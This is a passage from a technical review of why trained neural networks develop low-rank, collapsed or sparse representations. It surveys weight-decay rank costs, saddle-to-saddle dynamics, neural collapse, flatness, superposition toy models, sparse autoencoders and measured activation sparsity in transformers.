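The limit from the theorem, $R^{(0)}$, is a kind of rank. $R^{(1)}$ measures irregularity. It is at least twice the logarithm of the product of the nonzero singular values of the Jacobian, so it is large for functions that stretch their inputs a lot. In the linear example with singular values (1.414, 0) and ten layers, the two terms give 10 + 2 log 1.414 = 10.69, compared with an exact cost of 10.72.

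If the true rank is 2, a rank-1 function that fits $N$ scattered examples has an $R^{(1)}$ that grows like $\log N$, but its lower rank reduces the total penalty by one unit per layer. A million examples add only about 14 to $R^{(1)}$, so the depth at which the rank-1 function has the lower total penalty rises slowly with the amount of data.

Jacot trained networks of up to 30 layers on synthetic data with an optimal rank of 2. As depth increased, the rank of the middle weight matrix fell from 3 to 2 and then to 1. Beyond 25 layers, training failed and all the weights went to zero. At depth $L$, the sum of the squared weights was close to $3L+32$ for networks of rank 3, $2L+34$ for rank 2 and $L+25$ for rank 1, so its slope in $L$ matched the rank, as the theory predicts.

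By these fits, though, rank 2 should have a lower cost than rank 3 at every depth above 2, so the rank-3 networks had probably settled in local minima. The rank-1 networks did not fit the data, and Jacot never observed the winding rank-1 fits that are optimal at great depth in theory. The cost formula therefore describes the available solutions well but doesn't determine which one training finds.

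The theory also predicts where in the network compression occurs. In a deep network with nearly minimal weights, almost every weight matrix has $k$ singular values near 1 and the rest near 0. But Jacot found a counterexample in which minimizing the weights doesn't make the representations stabilize as depth grows. His proof that the representations are approximately $k$-dimensional in almost every layer requires a further condition, which a large learning rate enforces.

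This profile differs from what Ansuini and colleagues measured in image classifiers, where the estimated dimension peaked early and was lowest at the output. Their networks were convolutional and had a limited number of layers, so the measurements neither support nor refute a theorem about very deep, fully connected networks.

### Small initial weights

The starting point of training can also favour low rank, even without a penalty. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. At a *saddle point* the gradient is zero although moving in some directions would still lower the loss, so progress nearby is slow. The point where all the weights are zero is usually a saddle point, and a network with small initial weights starts close to it.

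In a two-layer linear network, the weights at first grow exponentially along the singular directions of the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets, at rates equal to the corresponding singular values (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026, *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*). If the singular values are 3 and 1 and the weights start at 0.001 in both directions, the weight in the weaker direction is only 0.01 when the weight in the stronger direction reaches 1.

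By then all the units have lined up with the strong direction, so the weight matrix has approximately rank 1. The network approaches the best rank-1 solution, which is another saddle, and the loss plateaus until the next direction has grown. The network adds directions in this way until it fits the data.

These saddles exist because wide networks contain narrow ones. If we add a unit with zero weights to a narrow network whose gradient is zero, the wider network computes the same function and its gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues prove this for fully connected, convolutional and attention layers. They also show that units with identical weights stay identical because they receive identical gradients, so a wide network can behave like a narrow one for a long time.

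In other architectures, the starting weights determine which units grow, and the result is sparse. In linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer, a unit grows roughly as $\dot v = v^2$, so larger units grow disproportionately faster. If two units start at 0.002 and 0.001, the second is still at about 0.002 when the first reaches 1. In the linear network, where growth is exponential, the first would stay twice as large as the second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that differences between directions in the data lead to low-rank weights, and differences between units at initialization lead to sparse weights.

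Their simulations support this distinction. When they made all the singular values of the correlation matrix equal, the linear network reached full rank without intermediate plateaus, while linear self-attention still learned in stages. Adding units had little effect in the linear network but shortened the plateaus in self-attention, because the largest initial values were then closer together.

Sparse weights in this sense mean that only a few units contribute to the layer's output, and they are the same units for every input, so the layer is low-dimensional as well as sparse. Other causes would be needed to explain why different inputs activate different small groups of neurons.

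The analysis of the dynamics covers two-layer networks trained in infinitely small steps, and it depends on the activation function. With the S-shaped function tanh, these networks develop rank-1 weights early in training, but nothing keeps the weights near that rank, so the networks probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general.

In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) prove that, along the optimal escape direction from the first saddle, the largest singular value of the $\ell$-th weight matrix is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as large as any other. This guarantees a factor of only 2 in layer 16. They suggest, but don't prove, that the network then visits further saddles of increasing bottleneck rank.

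Frei and colleagues prove that the rank is much lower in a narrower setting. They study a two-layer network with leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, and train only the first layer to separate two classes. If the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, the weights converge in direction to a matrix of rank at most 2. All the neurons that push the output towards one class end up identical, as do those that push it towards the other. Random Gaussian inputs are close enough to perpendicular only if the number of dimensions is at least roughly the square of the number of examples, and few real data sets have that many dimensions.

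They also trained two-layer networks with 512 neurons on CIFAR-10, a setting the theorem doesn't cover. They measured the *stable rank*, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. With the default initialization of TensorFlow, a standard software library, the stable rank never fell below 74. With smaller initial weights it quickly dropped to 3.25, and it rose above 10 only when the network began to overfit. Small initialization therefore does cause low rank, but the initial weights under common default settings may be too large to have much of this effect.

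### The classification objective

Since a classifier can treat all inputs of a class alike, its objective permits neural collapse. In 2020, Papyan and colleagues reported that classifiers trained well past the point of fitting their data often reach this state, which has four properties:

- The last-layer representations of all training inputs of a class converge to the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and point as far away from one another as possible, forming a *simplex*.
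- The output weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

The means of three classes form a two-dimensional equilateral triangle, and those of four form a three-dimensional tetrahedron. For $K$ classes, the centred means sum to zero, so they span at most $K-1$ dimensions. In a simplex, they span all $K-1$ and vary equally in each. The hundred one-hot vectors in the earlier example form such a simplex, which is why their participation ratio was 99.

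Theorists often explain neural collapse with the *unconstrained features model*. They assume that most of the network is flexible enough to map the training inputs to any feature vectors, so they treat those vectors as free variables and optimize them together with the weights of the remaining layers under weight decay. If only one layer remains, the simplex is optimal.

*Neural Collapse Versus Low-Rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) shows that this changes when several layers remain. With squared-error loss and ReLUs between the layers, a fully collapsed solution is not optimal for three layers and at least ten classes, or for four or more layers and at least six classes. The model has no offsets, so its collapsed class means are perpendicular and have rank $K$ instead of $K-1$. Keeping that many directions in every layer makes the weight-decay penalty large.

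Their lower-loss solution for ten classes assigns each class a different pair from a set of five items. In the middle layers, each class mean is nonzero only for its two items, so the ten means span five dimensions. The last hidden layer has neurons for each of the ten pairs. Before the ReLU, and up to scale, a neuron's value is −2 for the class with the same pair, 0 for classes that share one item with it, and 2 for classes that share none. The ReLU turns the −2 into 0, which raises the rank from five to ten and lets the output layer separate all the classes. For $K$ classes, this construction needs about $\sqrt{2K}$ dimensions, or about 45 for a thousand classes.

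The conflict affects only how the class means are arranged. Súkeník and colleagues prove that collapsing each class to a point in the last hidden layer is still optimal, and all their trained networks showed this collapse.

They also found the lower ranks in real networks. They attached four fully connected layers to a ResNet and trained it on CIFAR-10, penalizing only these layers and the features they received. The class means had rank 5 or 6 instead of 10. When they attached five layers and applied ordinary weight decay to the whole network, the rank in the third attached layer was 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 7 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a softer measure of rank fell from 8.96 in the first attached layer to 6.88 in the middle one and then rose to 7.73 in the last, which resembles Jacot's bottleneck. But they needed strong weight decay to get these results on CIFAR-10.

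*The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) extends the result to cross-entropy loss, mainly for linear layers. It also shows that a classifier needs only two dimensions for any number of classes. If the class means sit at different points on a circle and each class's score measures how far an input points in that class's direction, every input gets its highest score for the right class.

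With ten classes evenly spaced around a circle and vectors of length 1, the correct class scores only 0.19 higher than its neighbours, so the network must scale the scores up. In a deep network, this adds little to the weight decay penalty, because large singular values are penalised only slightly more than small ones. Garrod and Keating prove that, if weight decay is weak enough relative to depth, all but at most two singular values of the optimal output become exponentially small relative to the whole as the number of layers grows.

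Two properties of collapsed solutions may explain why researchers keep finding neural collapse. Garrod and Keating show that when weight decay is weak, some collapsed solutions are stationary points where no direction reduces the loss to second order, so gradient descent can stop there. As the network gets wider, the set of collapsed solutions also gains dimensions faster than the sets of lower-rank solutions. This would make collapsed solutions easier to reach, although that part of the explanation is heuristic. The heuristic fits the experiments of Súkeník and colleagues, in which wider models were more likely to reach neural collapse, even though their loss was higher.

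Collapse within classes can itself cause low-rank weights, as Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024) show in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*. When training with weight decay has converged, the gradient of the penalty cancels the gradient of the loss, so each weight matrix is proportional to its loss gradient. Each training example contributes a matrix of rank at most 1 to that gradient. If a layer maps all examples of a class to one point, and they have the same label, then in each later layer their contributions are proportional to the same rank-1 matrix. With $K$ classes, every later weight matrix therefore has rank at most $K$.

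If the collapse is incomplete, the distance from a weight matrix to the nearest matrix of rank at most $K$ is at most a constant times the remaining variation, divided by the weight decay $\lambda$. This holds for ordinary fully connected networks with smooth activation functions, not just the unconstrained features model. But the constant depends on the trained network and may be large, and the bound weakens as $\lambda$ decreases.

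### Do flat minima favour compression?

Another argument is that networks that discard information about their inputs early occupy more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to find them. A simple example is a network with a single hidden unit, $f(x) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b) + c$, and two training examples, $x=1$ and $x=2$, both with target 5.

If the unit outputs zero for both inputs, the network fits the data whenever $c = 5$. Then $v$ can take any value, and $w$ and $b$ can vary as long as the unit stays off, so these solutions form a three-dimensional set. If the unit is active for both inputs and responds to them differently, the network fits the data only when $v = 0$ and $c = 5$. Only $w$ and $b$ can then vary, so these solutions form a two-dimensional set, one dimension fewer than when the unit discards the difference between the inputs.

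More generally, suppose a network with $N$ weights $\theta$ and one output fits $n$ training examples exactly. Let $g_i = \nabla_\theta f(\theta, x_i)$ be the gradient of its output on example $i$. A small change to the weights that is perpendicular to every $g_i$ leaves its outputs on all $n$ examples the same, to first order. Such changes form a space of $N - n$ dimensions if the gradients are linearly independent, and more if they are not.

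When two inputs produce the same activations at some layer, their gradients can differ only for the weights before that layer. The earlier the layer, the fewer weights can make the gradients independent. With squared-error loss, the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss, is proportional to $\sum_i g_i g_i^\top$ at such a solution, where $g_i$ is the gradient for input $i$. The loss is therefore flat in more directions when the gradients are dependent.

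Discarding information plausibly leads to flatness, but not always. In the small example, setting $w = 0$ with $b > 0$ also makes the unit respond identically to both inputs, yet the gradients stay linearly independent because their entries for $w$ differ. Flatness can also occur without any loss of information. In a linear model, the gradient for an example is the input, so the inputs $x$ and $2x$ have linearly dependent gradients even if the model gives them different outputs.

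The argument also depends on training favouring flat regions. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, cite many studies in which gradient descent with small batches and a high learning rate often ended in flat minima. They ask what flatness implies for representations, measuring *sharpness* by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. This sum is not a count of flat directions, because a loss that curves slightly in many directions can have the same sum as one that curves strongly in a few.

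The connection comes from the first layer, which multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W$. If a small change to $W$ has little effect on the output, a small change to $x$ can't have a large effect either, because both act through the product $Wx$. For each training example,

$$\|\nabla_x f\|_2 \;\leq\; \frac{\|W\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\,\|\nabla_W f\|_F.$$

When a network fits its data exactly under squared-error loss, its sharpness is the average squared size of the output's gradients with respect to all the weights. Low sharpness therefore limits how strongly the output can respond to small changes in the input, unless $\|W\|_2$ is large. Chen and colleagues derive similar limits on how much of a small volume of inputs remains after the network transforms it. Across 181 pretrained vision transformers, they found that sharpness correlated with their measure of sensitivity.

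But a network can become less sensitive without becoming lower-dimensional. If it halves its response in every direction, the volume shrinks while the participation ratio stays the same. Chen and colleagues treat local dimensionality as a separate kind of compression and note that it need not correlate with sharpness.

Sharpness is also unreliable in classifiers. With cross-entropy loss, large weights alone can make a minimum look flat. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the function unchanged but can change the sharpness. Chen and colleagues extend their bounds to versions of sharpness that this rescaling doesn't affect. Overall, flatness is a reasonable explanation of why networks ignore small changes to their training inputs, but a poor one of why their representations have few dimensions.

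### Networks that these accounts don't cover

A very wide network with large initial weights can fit its data while each weight barely moves. Its output then depends almost linearly on these small changes, so training amounts to fitting a linear model on nearly fixed random features. Researchers call this the *lazy* or *kernel* regime. Jacot notes that it lacks the sparsity-like biases of other regimes, including the preference for low rank. If a lazy network has low-dimensional representations, they must come from the data or the architecture.

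The transition between lazy networks and those that learn features is gradual. As Zhang and colleagues increased the size of the initial weights, the plateaus became shorter, but networks with intermediate initial weights still learned approximately in order of increasing complexity.

In language models, weight decay at its usual strength seems to reduce rank only slightly. An attention layer multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix to determine how strongly tokens influence one another. This product is a two-layer linear network, so the cost formula applies with $L = 2$. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay lowered the rank of the product, as the formula suggests. But the matrices had nearly full rank at the default setting of 0.1, and raising it to 1.0 only about halved the rank.

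A weight matrix that looks approximately low-rank by its energy may still need its weaker directions to do its task. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) describes experiments on networks that had learned algorithms. For each weight matrix in the body of the network, the experimenters kept only the strongest directions of the change that training had made. With 50 directions, which held about 88 percent of the energy, accuracy was still at chance, and it began to recover only at about 80 to 100. Stronger weight decay made the networks even harder to compress in this way, although it did not change the spread of the singular values.

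## How can a sparse code hold more features than it has dimensions?

The pressures towards low rank limit how many dimensions a layer uses, but superposition allows the layer to represent more features than it has dimensions. If few features are active on any one input, their directions can overlap and the network can still distinguish most of them. This overlap causes *interference*, a false signal that one active feature produces in another.

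### Recovering a sparse vector from a few numbers

Suppose we multiply each supermarket receipt, a list of 10,000 quantities, by a fixed matrix with far fewer rows, and keep the resulting numbers. In general, many lists produce the same numbers. But if no receipt has more than 20 products on it, two receipts differ in at most 40 entries. If every set of 40 columns of the matrix is linearly independent, two different receipts can't produce the same numbers. A matrix with 40 rows can have this property, so 40 numbers are enough, in principle, to identify every receipt.

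*Compressed sensing* is the study of how to recover the original list in practice. A standard method chooses, from all the lists that fit the stored numbers, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With $m$ possible features, of which at most $k$ are active, this method needs $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions, up to a constant factor.

A neural network can't easily run such a search between two layers. Each neuron in the next layer starts from a weighted sum of the activations, so a feature is easiest to use if a single weighted sum recovers it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out what this requirement costs. Let feature $j$ have strength $z_j$ and direction $a_j$, so that the activation vector is $\sum_j z_j a_j$. Reading feature $i$ with a probe vector $b_i$ gives

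$$\hat z_i = z_i\langle b_i, a_i\rangle + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\langle b_i, a_j\rangle.$$

The second term is the interference. If at most $k$ features are active, with strengths of at most 1, the interference stays below $\epsilon$ as long as each overlap $\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$ is smaller than $\epsilon/k$. Garg and colleagues prove that about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough and that about $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ are necessary. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, with or without the linear readout. But the linear readout makes the number of dimensions needed grow roughly with $k^2$ rather than $k$. Adding an offset and a nonlinear function to each probe doesn't reduce that number much.

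"Exponentially many" can mislead at realistic sizes. For 20 active features and an error of at most 0.1, the construction needs overlaps below 0.005. Random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$, so this takes at least 40,000 dimensions, more than the 10,000 needed to give each product its own dimension. However, the guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. If the signs are random, most of the interference cancels, and 2,000 dimensions are enough to keep the typical error near 0.1.

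### A small network that learns to pack features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training finds such packings. In their synthetic data, each input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise uniformly random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m < n$ numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

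$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is both the direction of feature $i$ and its probe. Training minimizes the squared error $(x_i - x'_i)^2$, weighted by each feature's *importance* $I_i$ and summed over all features.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1-\|W_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first sum falls when the network represents more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap. In this linear version, representing more than $m$ features never lowers the total, so the network keeps the $m$ most important ones and drops the rest.

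The ReLU changes the second sum. When feature $i$ alone is active at full strength, its interference with feature $j$ adds $I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2$ to the loss. A negative overlap then adds nothing, and neither does a small positive one if $b_j$ is sufficiently negative.

The simplest packing puts two features in one dimension, with $W = (1, -1)$. The stored number is $x_1 - x_2$, and the outputs are its positive part and its negative part. If only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. If both are active at full strength, they cancel and both outputs are zero.

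Whether this is worthwhile depends on $p = 1 - S$, the probability that a feature is active. Suppose both features are equally important. Ignoring the second one and always outputting its average gives a loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$. Packing the two in opposite directions, with no bias, gives a loss of $p^2/3$, because errors occur only when both are active. Packing is therefore better whenever $p$ is below 4/7. At $p = 0.1$, its loss is 0.003, compared with 0.031 for ignoring the second feature.

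The two loss curves cross, so the best arrangement changes abruptly where they meet. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and they found it both in their formulas and in trained networks. Depending on the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature, the network left that feature out, stored it in the same dimension as the first, or used the whole dimension for it.

Larger networks went through several such changes. A network with 5 dimensions for 20 features of decreasing importance gave the five most important features perpendicular directions when trained on dense inputs. As the inputs became sparser, features began to share dimensions in opposite pairs, starting with the less important ones, until all were in superposition. When the features were equally important, their directions formed regular shapes, such as triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and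 colleagues suspect that this geometry is at least partly specific to the toy model.

Features that are common and correlated favour a low-dimensional code over superposition. In one experiment, six features came in three pairs, and the two members of a pair were always active together, though with unrelated strengths. When each pair was active less than about 5 percent of the time, the network used superposition, giving all six features separate directions in a plane. When the pairs were active more often, it merged members of a pair into one direction. Above about 50 percent, its solution was close to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance.

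### Five features in a plane

With five equally important and sufficiently sparse features in two dimensions, the best solution is a regular pentagon. The five directions are 72 degrees apart, so neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.309 and the others by cos 144° = −0.809. For vectors of length 1, the five readings before the bias and the ReLU are:

| Features active at strength 1 | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
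|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 0° and 72° | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| 0° and 144° | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the two negative readings, and a bias of −0.309 removes the false signal in the two neighbours. The bias also reduces the correct reading to 0.691, but longer vectors can compensate. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, a feature at full strength reads exactly 1 and the other four read 0. However, a feature with a strength below 0.309 also reads 0. Training produced a compromise, with a slight negative bias and slightly longer vectors.

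Two active neighbours are also harmless. With vectors of length 1 and a bias of −0.309, both read exactly 1.

The packing fails when two features 144 degrees apart are active together. Each of them falls to 0.191, while the absent feature between them receives 0.618. After the bias of −0.309, the outputs for the two active features are zero and the output for the absent one is 0.309. A better readout couldn't fix this, because the sum of the two vectors is exactly 0.618 times the vector between them, so the same point in the plane can represent either two strong features or one weaker one.

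Sparsity makes the packing workable by making such collisions rare. If each of the five features is active half the time, independently of the others, 81 percent of inputs have at least two active features. If each is active 5 percent of the time, 2.3 percent of inputs do, and at 1 percent, about one input in a thousand does. As the probability $p$ that a feature is active falls, the harm from collisions shrinks roughly with $p^2$, faster than the benefit of representing the feature, which shrinks in proportion to $p$.

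The same probability limits how many features fit. Elhage and colleagues point out that if each feature is active with a fixed probability $p$, adding features also increases the number active per input. The compressed-sensing bound then allows a number of features proportional to the number of dimensions, about $1/(p\log(1/p))$ per dimension up to a constant factor. That is about 22 features per dimension if each is active once in a hundred inputs, and 145 if each is active once in a thousand.

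Superposition doesn't make a representation low-dimensional relative to its layer. The pentagon spreads its variance evenly over both dimensions, so its participation ratio is 2, the maximum. Superposition doesn't make individual neurons sparse either, since a single active feature usually activates both neurons.

### Finding the features with a sparse autoencoder

In the toy model the features are known in advance, but in a real network researchers see only the activations. Elhage and colleagues suggested treating the search for features as a sparse coding problem, and the usual tool for it is now the *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a combination of entries from a learned dictionary:

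$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad \hat h = \sum_{i=1}^{D} z_i d_i.$$

The dictionary has more entries $d_i$ than the layer has neurons, so infinitely many combinations of entries give the same vector. Training therefore minimizes $\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total activity of the entries, which pushes most of their activities to zero.

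If the pentagon's features are active one at a time, the activations lie on five rays from the origin. A dictionary with one entry per ray describes each activation with a single number, so the autoencoder can find the right features. But when two features 144 degrees apart are both active at strength 1, the correct description has a total activity of 2, while a wrong description that uses only the feature between them has a total of 0.618, so the penalty favours the wrong one. The autoencoder, like the packing, therefore depends on few features being active at once.

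Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by Anthropic. They found entries that responded to famous people and places, sarcasm, and errors in computer code. They could change the model's output by changing the activity of these entries, which is evidence that some of the directions affect the computation. They acknowledge that their list of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous ways to check whether the features capture what the model computes.

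The penalty can also create features by combining simpler ones. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, considers a model that represents coloured shapes by adding one of three colour directions to one of three shape directions. Six dictionary entries would describe this code, but a larger dictionary could give each of the nine combinations its own entry. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the larger one has a lower loss because its penalty is smaller. If the six directions are perpendicular and every dictionary entry has length 1, describing a red square as "red" plus "square" has a penalty of 2, while a single "red square" entry has a penalty of 1.41.

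Smith notes, crediting Leo Gao, that an extremely large dictionary could have an entry for every data point. A sparse autoencoder will therefore find a sparse code whether or not the network uses one, so finding one is only weak evidence that the network does. The evidence is stronger if the entries stay the same when the dictionary grows, or if changing an entry has the effect expected from its supposed meaning.

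### Counting effective features

To measure how much superposition a layer has, one could count the active dictionary entries and divide by the number of neurons, but this would count an entry that is almost never active as much as one in constant use. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, weigh the entries by use. Let $p_i$ be entry $i$'s share of the total activity, summed over all entries and many inputs. The number of *effective features* $F$ and the superposition measure $\psi$ for a layer of $N$ neurons are

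$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}.$$

Five equally used features count as 5, so the pentagon has $\psi = 5/2 = 2.5$. Four entries with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 count as about 3.4.

Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so that $\psi > 1$ means superposition. This interpretation fails when some features are more active than others. Suppose three features share two neurons and have 90, 5 and 5 percent of the activity. Three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular, so some features must interfere, yet $F$ is about 1.5 and $\psi$ is 0.74. The measure describes how evenly the autoencoder spreads its activity across features, regardless of the angles between their directions.

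To validate the method, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models with 20 features and 5 neurons, at sparsities from 0.001 to 0.999. They computed reference values from each model's weights, then trained autoencoders with 40 entries on the activations alone and computed $\psi$ from those. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94, so the method can rank toy models by their amount of superposition without access to the true features. However, a high correlation in the counts doesn't show that the autoencoders found the right directions. A simpler measure, based on the size of the weights, failed on the autoencoders.

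To check whether the count keeps growing with the dictionary, they also trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on a task with a known structure, reporting whether a selected group of four bits contains an odd number of ones. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 or above, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew to 16 times the width of the layer. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, it kept rising as the autoencoder split single features into finer ones. With $\lambda$ at 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks measured with the same settings and not reading $F$ as a literal number of features.

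Their results on trained networks are exploratory:

- *Dropout*, which switches off a random fraction of neurons during training, reduced the number of effective features by up to half in the bit-counting task, and by more in narrow networks than in wide ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the network copies each feature onto several neurons to protect it, which leaves room for fewer features. But accuracy fell too, so these networks may simply have learned less.
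- In transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, $\psi$ never rose above 1. Squeezing the reversal model from 45 dimensions towards about 12 raised $\psi$ from 0.3 to 1, and squeezing it further destroyed its performance. This fits the toy model, because these tasks probably need most of their features on every input.
- *Grokking* is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has fitted its training data. In a network learning addition modulo 53, the number of effective features dropped sharply at that moment, as one would expect if the network replaced memorized answers with a compact rule. The result comes from a single random seed.

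The fourth experiment used Pythia-70M, a small language model whose layers produce vectors of 512 numbers, and existing autoencoders with 32,768 entries each. The number of effective features rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, rose again and then fell at the end. It peaked in the second layer's feedforward block. Bereska and colleagues give this peak as 5,600 in one part of their paper and 10,000 in another, so $\psi$ is about 11 or about 20.

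They compare this pattern to the early peak in intrinsic dimension that Ansuini and colleagues found in image classifiers. But the two quantities must differ, because vectors with 512 coordinates can't have an intrinsic dimension of 5,600. $\psi$ also depends on the dictionary. With 64 entries per neuron, $\psi$ could be anything up to 64, and no one knows the true features of Pythia-70M well enough to say which value is right.

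### How much superposition is there in real networks?

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition is the best solution when there are many sparse features, few dimensions and a reward for reconstructing every feature. They built all three conditions into their experiment. The first two are plausible for language, since there are far more possible topics than neurons and very few words refer to any given person. Real networks aren't trained to reconstruct features, but predicting text arguably rewards keeping many of them available.

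The indirect evidence comes from neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, such neurons are more common in later layers. Elhage and colleagues think this supports their model, because later layers detect more specific and therefore rarer things. But such neurons can also appear without superposition, as in the earlier example of the hundred rotated one-hot vectors.

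### The strong feature hypothesis

Many researchers have hoped that a large enough dictionary would describe everything a network does. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues that this hope depends on several assumptions. The first, which he considers well supported, is that networks represent some features as directions. The second, which is stronger, is that the whole computation consists of operations on such directions. The third is that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. He calls the strong assumptions together the *strong feature hypothesis* and gives several reasons to doubt it.

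Concepts have no natural level of detail. It is unclear whether "dog" is one feature or a combination of features for all the breeds, so it is also unclear how many features a dictionary should contain.

Some directions may also be used in the computation without corresponding to anything in the input or output. A program's loop counter is simple, but someone who only looked at which inputs made it large would struggle to work out what it was for.

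Smith's most fundamental argument, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. A chess program might follow the rule for moving a knight because of many small mechanisms, none of which represents the rule. If all knowledge had to be represented explicitly, the program would also need a representation of how to use each representation, and so on without end. Similarly, a feature that is active on Arabic text doesn't explain how the network recognizes Arabic.

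In the discussion below the essay, one commenter objected that researchers using existing methods can't tell whether the hypothesis is false or is true but involves features people can't interpret. Smith replied that a mechanism that has a clear function but doesn't break down into directions would count against the hypothesis. Another commenter argued that we should expect directions wherever a network has to make a decision, because a flat decision boundary has a single direction perpendicular to it. Smith agreed that such theoretical arguments exist but considered the question empirical. He thought the best reason to believe in linear features was that people have found many robust examples. Those examples support only the weaker claim that some features are directions.

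If the stronger claim is true, sufficiently good autoencoders should converge on one true set of features, but Smith wrote that he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. The levelling-off that Bereska and colleagues later found offers some support, but it concerns the number of features and depends on the penalty. In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that its title should have said that the hypothesis *is* wrong. He still considers autoencoders useful as approximations for exploring a model.

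### Curved features and large dictionaries

Some features don't fit on a single line. Engels and colleagues (2024) reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* that language models arrange some concepts of time in circles. Olah wrote in *What is a Linear Representation* that this work helped his team at Anthropic realize that some of their writing about linear features had been unclear.

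The pentagon shows why such features are hard to identify. Five points around a circle could be five separate features in superposition, or five values of a single circular variable, such as the time of day. A dictionary with five entries reconstructs them perfectly in both cases, so an autoencoder's reconstruction error alone can't distinguish the two. If the points are separate features, their strengths should vary independently, and several should sometimes be active at once. If they are values of one variable, the points between them should be meaningful, and moving the activations around the circle should change the output smoothly, as it did in Goodfire's simulated car. In that case, counting the five entries as five features would overstate the amount of superposition.

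A sparse dictionary can give a short description of each input, but it doesn't summarize the whole layer in few dimensions. A low-dimensional summary uses the same few numbers for every input. The Pythia-70M dictionaries replace 512 numbers with 32,768, most of which are zero on any given input. If 50 entries were active, their strengths and about 540 bits to identify them would describe the activation vector. The next input may need a different 50 entries, so a researcher who wants to understand the whole layer still has to interpret all 32,768.

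## What is the evidence that training prefers sparse activity?

A sparse autoencoder finds few active features per input because its loss penalizes activity. The idea behind the penalty comes from neuroscience. In 1961, Horace Barlow proposed that the early stages of the senses recode their input to remove redundancy, the part of a signal that is predictable from the rest. He later argued that the brain represents each stimulus with as few active neurons as possible.

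In 1996, Olshausen and Field described small patches of photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns. They adjusted the patterns to minimize the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The patterns became small, oriented edge detectors, much like those neuroscientists had found in the visual cortex. Principal component analysis also removes correlations but has no such penalty, and its patterns spread over the whole patch.

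Olshausen and Field's result shows that natural images have sparse descriptions. But their training objective rewarded sparsity, so we can't infer from their experiment whether a network trained only to classify images or predict text would also become sparse.

### How many neurons are active in a transformer?

The first large study of this question was by Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*. They looked at the feed-forward blocks of transformers, which alternate with the attention layers. Such a block computes

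$$f(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\langle k_i, x\rangle)\, v_i,$$

so neuron $i$ adds a multiple of its output vector $v_i$ whenever the input $x$ points sufficiently in the direction $k_i$.

T5-Base, a text model, has 24 of these blocks with 3,072 neurons each. Before training, about half of the neurons were active on any token, because random weights give positive and negative sums equally often. After training, an average of 2.7 percent were active, or about 83 neurons per block, with individual blocks ranging from 1.1 to 12.0 percent. In the trained image classifier ViT-B/16, 6.3 percent were active, and neither model's training objective penalized activity.

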